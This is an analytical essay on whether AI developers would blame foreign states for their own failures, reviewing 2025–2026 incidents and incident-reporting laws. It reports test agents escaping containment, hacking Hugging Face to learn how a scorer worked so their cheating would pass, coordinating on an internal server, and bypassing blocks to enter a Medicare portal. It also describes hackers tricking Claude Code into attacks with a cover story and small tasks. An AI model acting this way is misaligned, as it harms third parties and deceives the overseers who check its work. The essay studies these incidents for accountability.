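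Harmful answers from a chatbot are harder to blame on a state. Few people would believe that a foreign government made a chatbot give a teenager dangerous advice, unless hackers had altered the model or its instructions. Users can often repeat the question and show that the fault is still there. But governments do try to influence models by filling the web with propaganda, so a developer whose chatbot repeated Russian falsehoods could plausibly blame Russia instead of its own choice of sources.

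Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. When weights are stolen, a foreign state is an obvious suspect, because having them could save a rival a great deal of time and money. Blaming a state shifts attention from how well the developer protected its most valuable files to how much a foreign power wanted them. It also presents the company's loss as a national one. But criminals, competitors and disgruntled employees may want weights too, so a state's motive alone is weak evidence that it was responsible.

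A training run, the long computation that produces a model, can fail outright or produce a model that performs poorly or behaves dangerously. The public rarely hears about such failures, but investors and government customers may ask where the money went. A claim of sabotage would excuse the engineers and be difficult to disprove.

A developer has the most blame to shift when its AI agent attacks someone else. The attack may be a loss of control, meaning that the agent acted outside what its developer authorised, in ways the developer did not intend and may not have noticed. The developer could say that foreign hackers had hijacked the agent or fed it malicious instructions. Both can happen, and either would make the developer another victim of the attack rather than its source. But the organisation under attack has its own logs, which may contradict the developer's account.

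### Why the motive could be stronger

Rivalry with China already shapes American policy on AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could undermine America's lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a camp that opposes all requirements on developers, even tests for weapons-related abilities, because they might let China win. People who think this way will readily believe that China attacked an American developer. They may also conclude that the developer needs protection more than rules, a response few other breached companies could hope for.

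Some developers also risk little from Chinese retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, do not offer their services in China, so they have much less to lose there than Google did in 2010.

An AI developer controls more of the evidence than most victims do. Malicious code that hits a bank may turn up on other networks, but outsiders cannot inspect a model that its developer has never released, or afford to repeat a large training run. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, noted that the public still did not know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how OpenAI detected the breach or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI held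 most of the answers, which would show how far the incident was an internal failure.

The victim of an agent's attack may not press for answers either. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A victim that does not sue usually cannot force the developer to hand over its records.

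Admitting a model failure can also cost a developer more than a breach costs most companies. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). By comparison, the four companies that settled with the SEC over SolarWinds paid about $7 million in total. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under the state's consumer protection laws, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. Customers might also leave. Jake Williams of the security research company IANS asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if a failure of its own controls caused the incident. Blaming a foreign hacker could weaken the case for new rules and reassure some customers that the model itself was safe.

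### Why it could be weaker

A developer that blames foreign spies for a breach admits that they were able to get in. This is especially awkward for a developer that asks the public to trust it with a technology it calls dangerous. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. Announcing that a foreign government had stolen the weights would give the attorney general reason to check whether the developer had done so.

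Blaming foreign hackers would also invite federal intervention. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and that OpenAI delayed a model at the government's request. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that these controls already work as a kill switch without proper legal safeguards. A developer that says China has its weights, or has tampered with its models, gives officials a national security reason to go further. They could restrict who may use its models, vet its staff or supervise its security. Federal investigators would also want the developer's logs, and might find in them the ordinary mistake that the claim had hidden.

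OpenAI's response to an earlier intrusion fits this reluctance. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported in 2024 that executives had told staff but not the public or the FBI. The executives did not consider the intrusion a national security threat because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. A company eager to blame a state could at least have hinted at foreign involvement, but OpenAI treated the apparent lack of a foreign link as a reason to stay quiet. This is only one case, and OpenAI faced less scrutiny then than it does now.

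### Excuses that compete with a foreign state

The simple model of false claims compared blaming a state with a payoff of zero. A developer with a good alternative has a higher standard to meet. If E is the early gain from the claim, L the further gain if nobody corrects it, C the cost of exposure and q the chance of exposure, then a rival excuse worth R changes the condition to

E + (1 − q)L − qC > R

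which gives

q < (E + L − R) / (L + C)

With the earlier invented values of E = 10, L = 30 and C = 20, the threshold was 0.8. A rival excuse worth 15 lowers it to 25/50, or 0.5, and one worth 30 lowers it to 0.2. So a developer may gain a lot by blaming a state and still gain more from a different excuse.

AI developers can explain a security failure by saying that the model was too capable to contain. Klonick argues that OpenAI did this when it attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to models so able and persistent that they fought their way out, when it could have emphasised that the test environment was badly built. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Klonick wrote, noting that OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies similarly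 objects to companies presenting such escapes as something that happened to them, when one person had turned down the safety limits and another had designed the test environment.

Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged the intrusion, and the excuse was partly true. The models did find and use a previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced their safeguards. Like "a sophisticated state actor attacked us", the excuse blames a failure on the opponent's strength. But here the opponent is the company's own product, so the excuse can raise the company's value as well as protect its reputation. Its weakness is that it frightens legislators. Klonick thinks it also steers them towards kill switches, when audits of test environments and liability for harm to others would address what went wrong.

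A developer can also blame a rogue employee. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, in violation of its policies. This presented the model as sound and the company as wronged, but xAI did not explain why one person could change the instructions unchecked. It promised new checks and began publishing the instructions.

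AI developers can also blame users, particularly in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. In its response that November, OpenAI argued that his "misuse" of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm, and cited terms that forbid such use. Blaming the user helps a company more in court than blaming a state would, because it disputes the company's responsibility for the harm. But it can look callous, and it does not help when nobody outside the company was using the model.

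Finally, a company can blame its staff to protect its AI's reputation. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said only one service in one region had been affected.

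Amazon's choice is surprising because Timothy Coombs's research on corporate crises found that human error attracts far more blame than a technical accident. But Amazon sells Kiro, and customers might decide not to buy it if they thought the agent was unreliable. If they thought an engineer had made a mistake, they might conclude only that they should set their permissions carefully. xAI's explanation similarly protected its product. A developer may therefore accept considerable blame for its people if this keeps the blame off its model.

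Blaming a capable model or a careless user is also safer than accusing a state, because it does not attract the attention of intelligence agencies or require evidence about a foreign power. These excuses are least useful when someone has stolen weights, because they do not account for the theft. They help only slightly more after a failed training run, when investors already suspect that the staff made mistakes.

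### What developers must tell officials

A developer that publicly blames a foreign government for an incident may also have to report the incident to officials. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Arnold and Llerena note that all three laws define "critical safety incident" the same way.

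California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of incident. The first is someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, and the second is the developer losing control of the model. Both count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

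Arnold and Llerena concluded that arguably none of the three laws required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the incident a mistake.

The definition also gives developers a reason to prefer an outside culprit. If a model deceived its developer and copied its weights to a stranger's server, the developer may have to report this even though nobody was hurt. If a foreign state stole the weights, the developer has to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also warns that California's law will often not cover theft of weights by a foreign state.

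SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban might well apply if a developer falsely blamed a hostile state for an AI agent's dangerous behaviour, because that could hide a catastrophic risk. It probably wouldn't cover a false claim that a hostile state caused an outage. The law exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest error after a proper investigation should be safe. A self-serving guess might not be, because a developer can sincerely believe a claim without reasonable grounds. But the deterrent is small, since legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

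New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports and lists what they should contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises both.

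| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Applies since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Contents of the report | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role and root cause analysis, among others |

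New York's shorter deadline may matter less than it seems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), under Hochul's memo on the law, the 72 hours started when a developer determined that an incident had occurred. A developer could argue that the 72 hours have not started because it is still investigating a possible foreign attack. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to IRMI, so a victim cannot sue under it.

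California and New York require so little detail that an incident report would rarely expose a false story. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. An employee who knows the real cause may be a better check. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not. California's legislators removed contractors from that protection.

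The European rules would better test a claim that a hostile state was responsible, because the code requires developers to analyze the root cause. Blaming a hostile state would not exempt a developer from reporting either, because the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and its examples include both cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out. But the Institute for Law & AI explains that the Commission's reading does not bind the courts, and that the Act may not cover models a developer uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU, but not an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a software registry.

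The American rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The following month Governor Gavin Newsom responded to recent incidents with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directs officials to recommend a broader definition that covers losses of control such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The Institute for Law & AI wants the new definition to cover any theft of unreleased weights, whether or not it causes harm. It also wants the state to be able to compel testimony and examine the systems involved, which would let officials check a developer's claim about who was responsible. On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next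 steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override the three states' incident-reporting rules, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter federal system in which developers would notify an agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could then investigate the cause with extensive access to the model. Slabe would make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI, unless it can prove it took reasonable precautions. Under such a law, a developer that blamed a foreign state would still have to show its own defences had been adequate.

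### Sabotage as an explanation for a failed training run

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that pushes too far ahead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea modeled on nuclear deterrence. A state that builds a vastly superior AI could dominate its rivals, and one that loses control of such an AI could endanger everyone. Both dangers give rivals reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and Hendrycks and his coauthors think attacking a project is much easier than defending it.

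The forms of sabotage the paper describes could easily look like bad engineering. An insider could tamper with training data or weights. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, which secretly damaged Iran's centrifuges. It also notes that training runs are unpredictable even without errors, "providing cover to many cyberattacks".

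The same unpredictability would let a developer blame sabotage for an ordinary failure. If good sabotage looks like an ordinary failure, a lack of evidence will not disprove the claim. Suppose that states sabotage 10 out of every 1,000 large training runs, that 9 of those 10 disappoint, and that 20% of the other 990, or 198 runs, disappoint for ordinary reasons. Sabotage then explains only 9 of the 207 disappointing runs, or about 4%. If half of all saboteurs leave no trace, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the chance of sabotage only to about 2%. The numbers are invented, but they show that an investigation can fail to rule out an explanation that was improbable from the start.

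The theory also makes the excuse flattering, because it implies that a foreign power thought the project important enough to attack. And if rivals attack projects that seem to be slipping out of control, a developer or its government could worry that admitting a loss of control would provoke an attack.

But the theory is a forecast, and no state is publicly known to have sabotaged the training of a leading AI model. Developers can partly test a claim of sabotage before announcing it, and those that run no tests are guessing. They save copies of a model at intervals during training, so engineers can restart from an earlier copy, compare the training data with the originals, and see whether the fault returns.

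A developer's false claim of sabotage could be unusually dangerous, because a government that believed it might retaliate for an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each kind of attack means, so that nobody misreads one and escalates. The responses they discuss go as far as physical strikes on data centres. Suspicion would also fall on the developer's staff, particularly employees from the accused country.

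### What future incidents could show

If their other excuses are as good as they seem, developers should rarely accuse a state after an outage, a harmful answer or an attack by an agent. They should do so more often after thefts of weights and after training failures, although they may make claims about training failures privately to investors or officials, where nobody else can check them.

How developers explain an incident probably also depends on who holds the evidence. When a developer's agent has attacked another organisation that kept good logs, the developer will probably usually admit the connection and dispute the cause, perhaps by stressing the model's ability or a mistake by staff or suppliers. When only the developer has the records, it is likely to make vague references to sophisticated attackers more often. Developers are also likely to mention China more often when they ask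 for favourable laws than when they explain their own failures.

If a developer blamed a foreign government within days of an incident, and its internal messages later showed that engineers had already traced the fault to its own model, this would be good evidence that AI companies can behave as badly as the worst organisations that blamed hackers. If developers repeatedly disclosed attacks by their own agents that no outsider had noticed, this would suggest the motive to blame foreign hackers is weak, unless they expected the news to leak anyway.

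## What AI developers said after incidents in 2025 and 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of how an AI developer explains an attack by its own agents. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside reviewers have each published an account, so readers can follow what the two companies knew almost day by day.

### Five days in July

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems and reached some internal data and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that autonomous AI agents had carried out "end to end" over a weekend. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that OpenAI's models were involved.

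Hugging Face did not hint at who its frightening, unidentified attacker might be, though many readers would have believed a hint about China or Russia. It described two weaknesses in its own software and said that serious alerts would in future reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert about this attack had taken longer.

Hugging Face speculated that the attacker was using either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable one that had none. In both cases it assumed that someone meant to attack, when the true cause was a developer's test gone wrong. If Hugging Face had also guessed that a foreign state was responsible, it would have accused that government of something an American company's models had done.

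The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, OpenAI's agents had already left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI says it did not know this at the time.

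On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its network. Staff linked it to a test of its models' hacking ability but saw no connection with Hugging Face. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with a breach, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the breach.

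### Whether OpenAI had a choice

Once the credentials matched, a false story would very likely have been exposed. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, knew that an OpenAI server was somehow involved, and had already gone to the authorities. In the simple model of false claims, a claim that is certain to be exposed (q = 1) is worth E − C. With the invented values used earlier, that is 10 − 20 = −10, so OpenAI would have done better to offer no excuse. A company in this position would have confessed even if it had a strong motive to blame foreign hackers.

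OpenAI could have falsely claimed that foreign hackers had created the unauthorised administrator accounts that appeared in its systems and had used its models to attack Hugging Face. The claim would have been plausible, because when a company's server appears in an attacker's traffic, the usual explanation is that someone has taken the server over. But many employees would have had to keep quiet, and CrowdStrike, which OpenAI brought in early, would have had to accept the story or stay silent about it.

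OpenAI gave better evidence of good faith a few hours earlier, when it told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials before learning how much Hugging Face knew. A company trying to hide its role could have waited. The evidence is still modest, because warning the owner in such cases is routine and the staff who did it may not have thought about what would follow.

### An explanation that changed

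In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, both statements seemed less accurate.

Outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that most agents already had the answer, and adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to fool. OpenAI's July account of the motive was probably an honest error, since OpenAI had called its findings preliminary and the corrected motive is no more embarrassing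 than the original.

The description of the environment is harder to excuse because people inside the company had seen the environment fail. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that they were supposed to use only for fetching software. An OpenAI team noticed this in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

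On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server offline, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The events that ended at Hugging Face began a day later. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. So people in the company had the information, but it had not reached those who needed it, much as at Yahoo in 2014. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

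OpenAI published most of this voluntarily, which counts in its favour, but it was more forthcoming in some places than in others. Its 37-page technical report includes the decision of 27 June to let the test continue. The shorter summary, published the same day as the report, leaves that decision out of its timeline of 16 events.

### What the outside review covered

Three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The report finds that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. There was far too much material for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe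 as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers looked almost entirely at the last week. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot confirm who at OpenAI knew about the warnings or why the tests resumed. The answers determine how far the intrusion was an internal failure, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them. CrowdStrike may know more, but OpenAI describes it as an expert retained to assist its lawyers, so its findings may be legally privileged.

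OpenAI could also remove anything from the review that was not already public. The reviewers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In a footnote, they say they worried that such a review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings. Investigators who depend on law firms for their next case face a similar pressure, though few acknowledge it in print.

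Critics had been asking for more information since July. Three days after the admission, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Fortune also reported that OpenAI added a seven-point update to its original post when Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem on 29 July.

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the August report contains no code and, more importantly, omits the instructions that researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. The omission matters because OpenAI had said in July that the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks by complex routes. The people who wrote the instructions bear more of the blame if they encouraged the agents to stop at nothing, but the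 models look worse if they were told to stay within bounds. OpenAI has conceded that some tasks may have had no solution and that it let the agents work on them for an exceptionally long time.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself. In Australia the victim seems to have noticed nothing, which made the incident a harder test of OpenAI's honesty. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

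OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, until 10 September, 83 days after the event and at least 29 days after finding it. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. In it, the company reported a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions without a password.

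The email seems to have been accurate, and it listed what the model had read and the small test file it had written. But it presented an intrusion by OpenAI's agent as the discovery of a flaw in someone else's server, which mildly shifted the blame. The agency's staff did not look at the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September and criticised OpenAI's response. Albanese said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes an assurance that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Headlines called the incident a hack, though iTnews put the verb in quotation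 marks in *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

Two days later the news site The Record raised the possibility that the government was blaming an AI agent for its own mistake. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined old copies of the website's code. The site had needed no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also let guests in automatically, and the code sent anyone looking for statistics to guest access. The "internal" file names that Albanese mentioned may have been visible to every visitor, and the files the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been charts that the site produced on request. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

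The documents that came out later make the innocent version less likely. In an email written before any politician had spoken, OpenAI described a model reading parts of the site's internal program files and settings, which goes well beyond opening a page meant for guests. On 15 September the agency's own security team confirmed a vulnerability. According to the same timeline, the agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. The nonprofit research lab Transluce found public traces of agents using attack techniques against that body and two American sites in May and June, and linked them to OpenAI.

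Both sides were probably at fault. The guest entrance may have let the agent in, and the flaw may have let it go further than any guest should. In that case, a real intrusion would have hit a badly prepared system, as in the 2016 Australian census. Albanese's complaint about the delay is sound however the agent got in. But the more the public heard about a rogue agent, the less likely it was to ask why an anonymous visitor could give instructions to a government server. The story was also useful to the government, which planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. None of this shows that anyone in the government set out to mislead, and it later released nearly 100 pages of messages that show its own delays.

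OpenAI had an obvious reply but did not use it. It said publicly that its models "took actions we did not intend" and had nothing to add when The Record asked for details. In October it appeared before an Australian inquiry and admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A company facing new legislation may prefer to accept too much blame rather than argue with the government drafting it. The inquiry does not seem to have published a finding on how to divide the fault. Logs from the agent and the server would probably settle the question, but neither side had released any when The Record looked into the matter.

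### Anthropic and the Chinese hackers

One AI developer, Anthropic, did attribute an incident to a foreign state, but the incident was deliberate misuse of its model. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at only a handful of points in each attack.

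The internal failure, if there was one, was that Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the attack. Anthropic said the hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. That took ingenuity but hardly the resources of a government. The attribution therefore explains the motive for stealing these organisations' secrets much better than it explains why Claude helped.

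Kevin Beaumont, an outside expert who had also studied the traffic that hit X, objected that Anthropic's report gave defenders no technical traces to look for. Other experts doubted that an AI model could do as much of a hacker's work as the report claimed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. LeCun was not neutral, because Meta published such models and competed with Anthropic.

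Anthropic quickly corrected an exaggeration in its report, which had first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said that Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had already acknowledged in the report that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials. It answered the charge that it was building a dangerous tool by saying that defenders need the same abilities, and it said it had informed the authorities and the organisations affected. In December Logan Graham, one of its senior researchers, testified about the campaign before a House committee. But Anthropic does not seem to have published the evidence behind its attribution. It claimed "high confidence", which is more than most companies offer, but readers had to take that rating on trust. SonicWall's customers also had to take its attribution on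 trust, and SonicWall gave them no confidence rating.

The doubts about what agents can do became harder to defend eight months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. That break-in makes Anthropic's description of the earlier attack easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of who was behind the earlier attack.

Anthropic's motive also differs from that of a company making excuses. It could probably have kept quiet, because few outsiders could have connected the attacks with Claude. But reporting Chinese espionage strengthened the argument for restricting exports of AI chips to China, which Anthropic supported, and for its decision two months earlier to stop serving companies under Chinese control. The report also advertised how capable Claude was, though none of these benefits makes the claim false.

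### Blaming the contractor

In August 2026 Meta said that its Muse Spark model had escaped from a test and hacked a third party. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside company that tests models for several developers (Scott, *Meta pinned its model breakout on Irregular*). Anthropic reportedly blamed Irregular for three incidents of its own. Irregular replied that it had no "current open issues" with its test setup.

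Scott's short commentary quotes only fragments of these statements, so it is weak evidence of exactly what each company admitted. According to the headline, OpenAI blamed Irregular too, but the article doesn't quote OpenAI doing so. In any case, the Hugging Face intrusion began in an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

Blaming a testing contractor is safer than blaming most other suppliers, because the contractor depends on a few developers for its work and may not want to quarrel with any of them. Irregular's reply was mild, and its use of the word "current" does not rule out a problem that it had already fixed. Meta's and Anthropic's accounts agree, which is some evidence that the fault was real, since a mistake in a shared test would affect every customer. The evidence is weaker because both companies had the same reason to blame Irregular.

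Blaming a misconfiguration also undermines developers' other possible excuse, that the model was too capable to contain. If the contractor left a way out by mistake, the escape is weaker evidence of the model's ability. The explanation doesn't clear Meta either, because Meta chose the contractor and could have checked for itself before the test that the model had no route to the outside.

### How the predictions have fared

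Developers' incentives made them unlikely to blame a state for an attack by their own agents, and the cases so far fit that expectation. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each accepted that their models had done the damage, and none is known to have suggested foreign interference. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence, because a lie would have been exposed quickly. The Medicare case is better evidence, because OpenAI could have kept quiet but told the agency, though after a delay.

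Developers were also expected to admit their connection to an incident but argue about its cause, pointing to the model's abilities or to mistakes by staff and suppliers. Meta blamed a supplier, and OpenAI pointed to its model's abilities in the Hugging Face case. The Medicare case fits less well, because although OpenAI drew attention to the flaw in the agency's website in a private email, it accepted the blame in public and left the argument about the website to journalists.

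A third prediction, that developers would talk vaguely about sophisticated attackers when only they had the records, has been the least accurate. Anthropic had almost all the evidence about the 2025 espionage campaign, yet it named a country and stated its confidence. Its report slightly supports the related guess that developers would bring up China more often in policy arguments than as an excuse, but this is only one case. None of these incidents was a theft of model weights or a failed training run, so the predictions about those remain untested.

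Repeated disclosure of attacks that no outsider had noticed would suggest that the motive to blame foreign hackers is weak. OpenAI has made several such disclosures. A week after admitting that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, it reported that its models had also got into four accounts on other services, two of which they had only read. On 20 July, a day before the Hugging Face admission, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped a test and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This earlier disclosure is stronger evidence because OpenAI was not yet under public pressure to admit anything, though a stranger might have found the GitHub post.

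The later disclosures are weaker evidence because OpenAI may have judged that the Medicare incident would come out anyway. After July, researchers and reporters were searching for traces of OpenAI's agents, and Transluce published its findings on the day Albanese spoke. Any list like this one is also biased, because when only the developer knows about an incident, outsiders can count it only if the developer discloses it. The least honest companies may therefore have the fewest recorded incidents.

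## Whether outsiders could tell an AI failure from a state attack

In the simple model of false claims, with the invented values used earlier, a false claim was worth making only if the chance of exposure was below 80%. When a developer blames a foreign state for its own AI's failure, that chance depends mostly on who else holds records of the incident, because the traces an AI agent leaves on its target are easy to mistake for a government's work.

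### What the target sees

Security companies describe fairly consistent signs that an AI agent is at work. LimaCharlie, which sells security software, says that people pause unevenly between commands, while ordinary scripts run fixed steps at perfectly regular intervals. An agent works as fast as a script but changes its plan when something fails. According to Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), an agent corrects and retries a failed command almost instantly and fills logs much faster than a person would. But Netwrix also notes that a well-written script can produce all of these signs.

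The speed of the Hugging Face intrusion was weak evidence of whether an AI or a human team carried it out. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, puts the intrusion at roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That averages fewer than three a minute, which a few people working in shifts with ordinary scripts could manage.

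*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) asked three security and AI safety experts how to distinguish an autonomous agent from a person using AI. The experts trusted timing least, because an agent can operate only during office hours. They put more weight on what an attacker produces. A person usually does the minimum, such as disguising one function in a program, whereas an agent might disguise the whole program. An agent may also use very advanced methods for a trivial purpose. And it may carry out every step itself, while human criminals often buy stolen passwords from each other and leave traces on the markets they use.

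Three expert opinions are weak evidence, and they predate the Hugging Face intrusion. That incident fits one of the signs the experts gave, since the agents used a previously unknown flaw and stolen credentials mainly to learn how a test was scored, which no intelligence service would want to know. But outsiders probably couldn't tell that the aim was so trivial until OpenAI explained the test.

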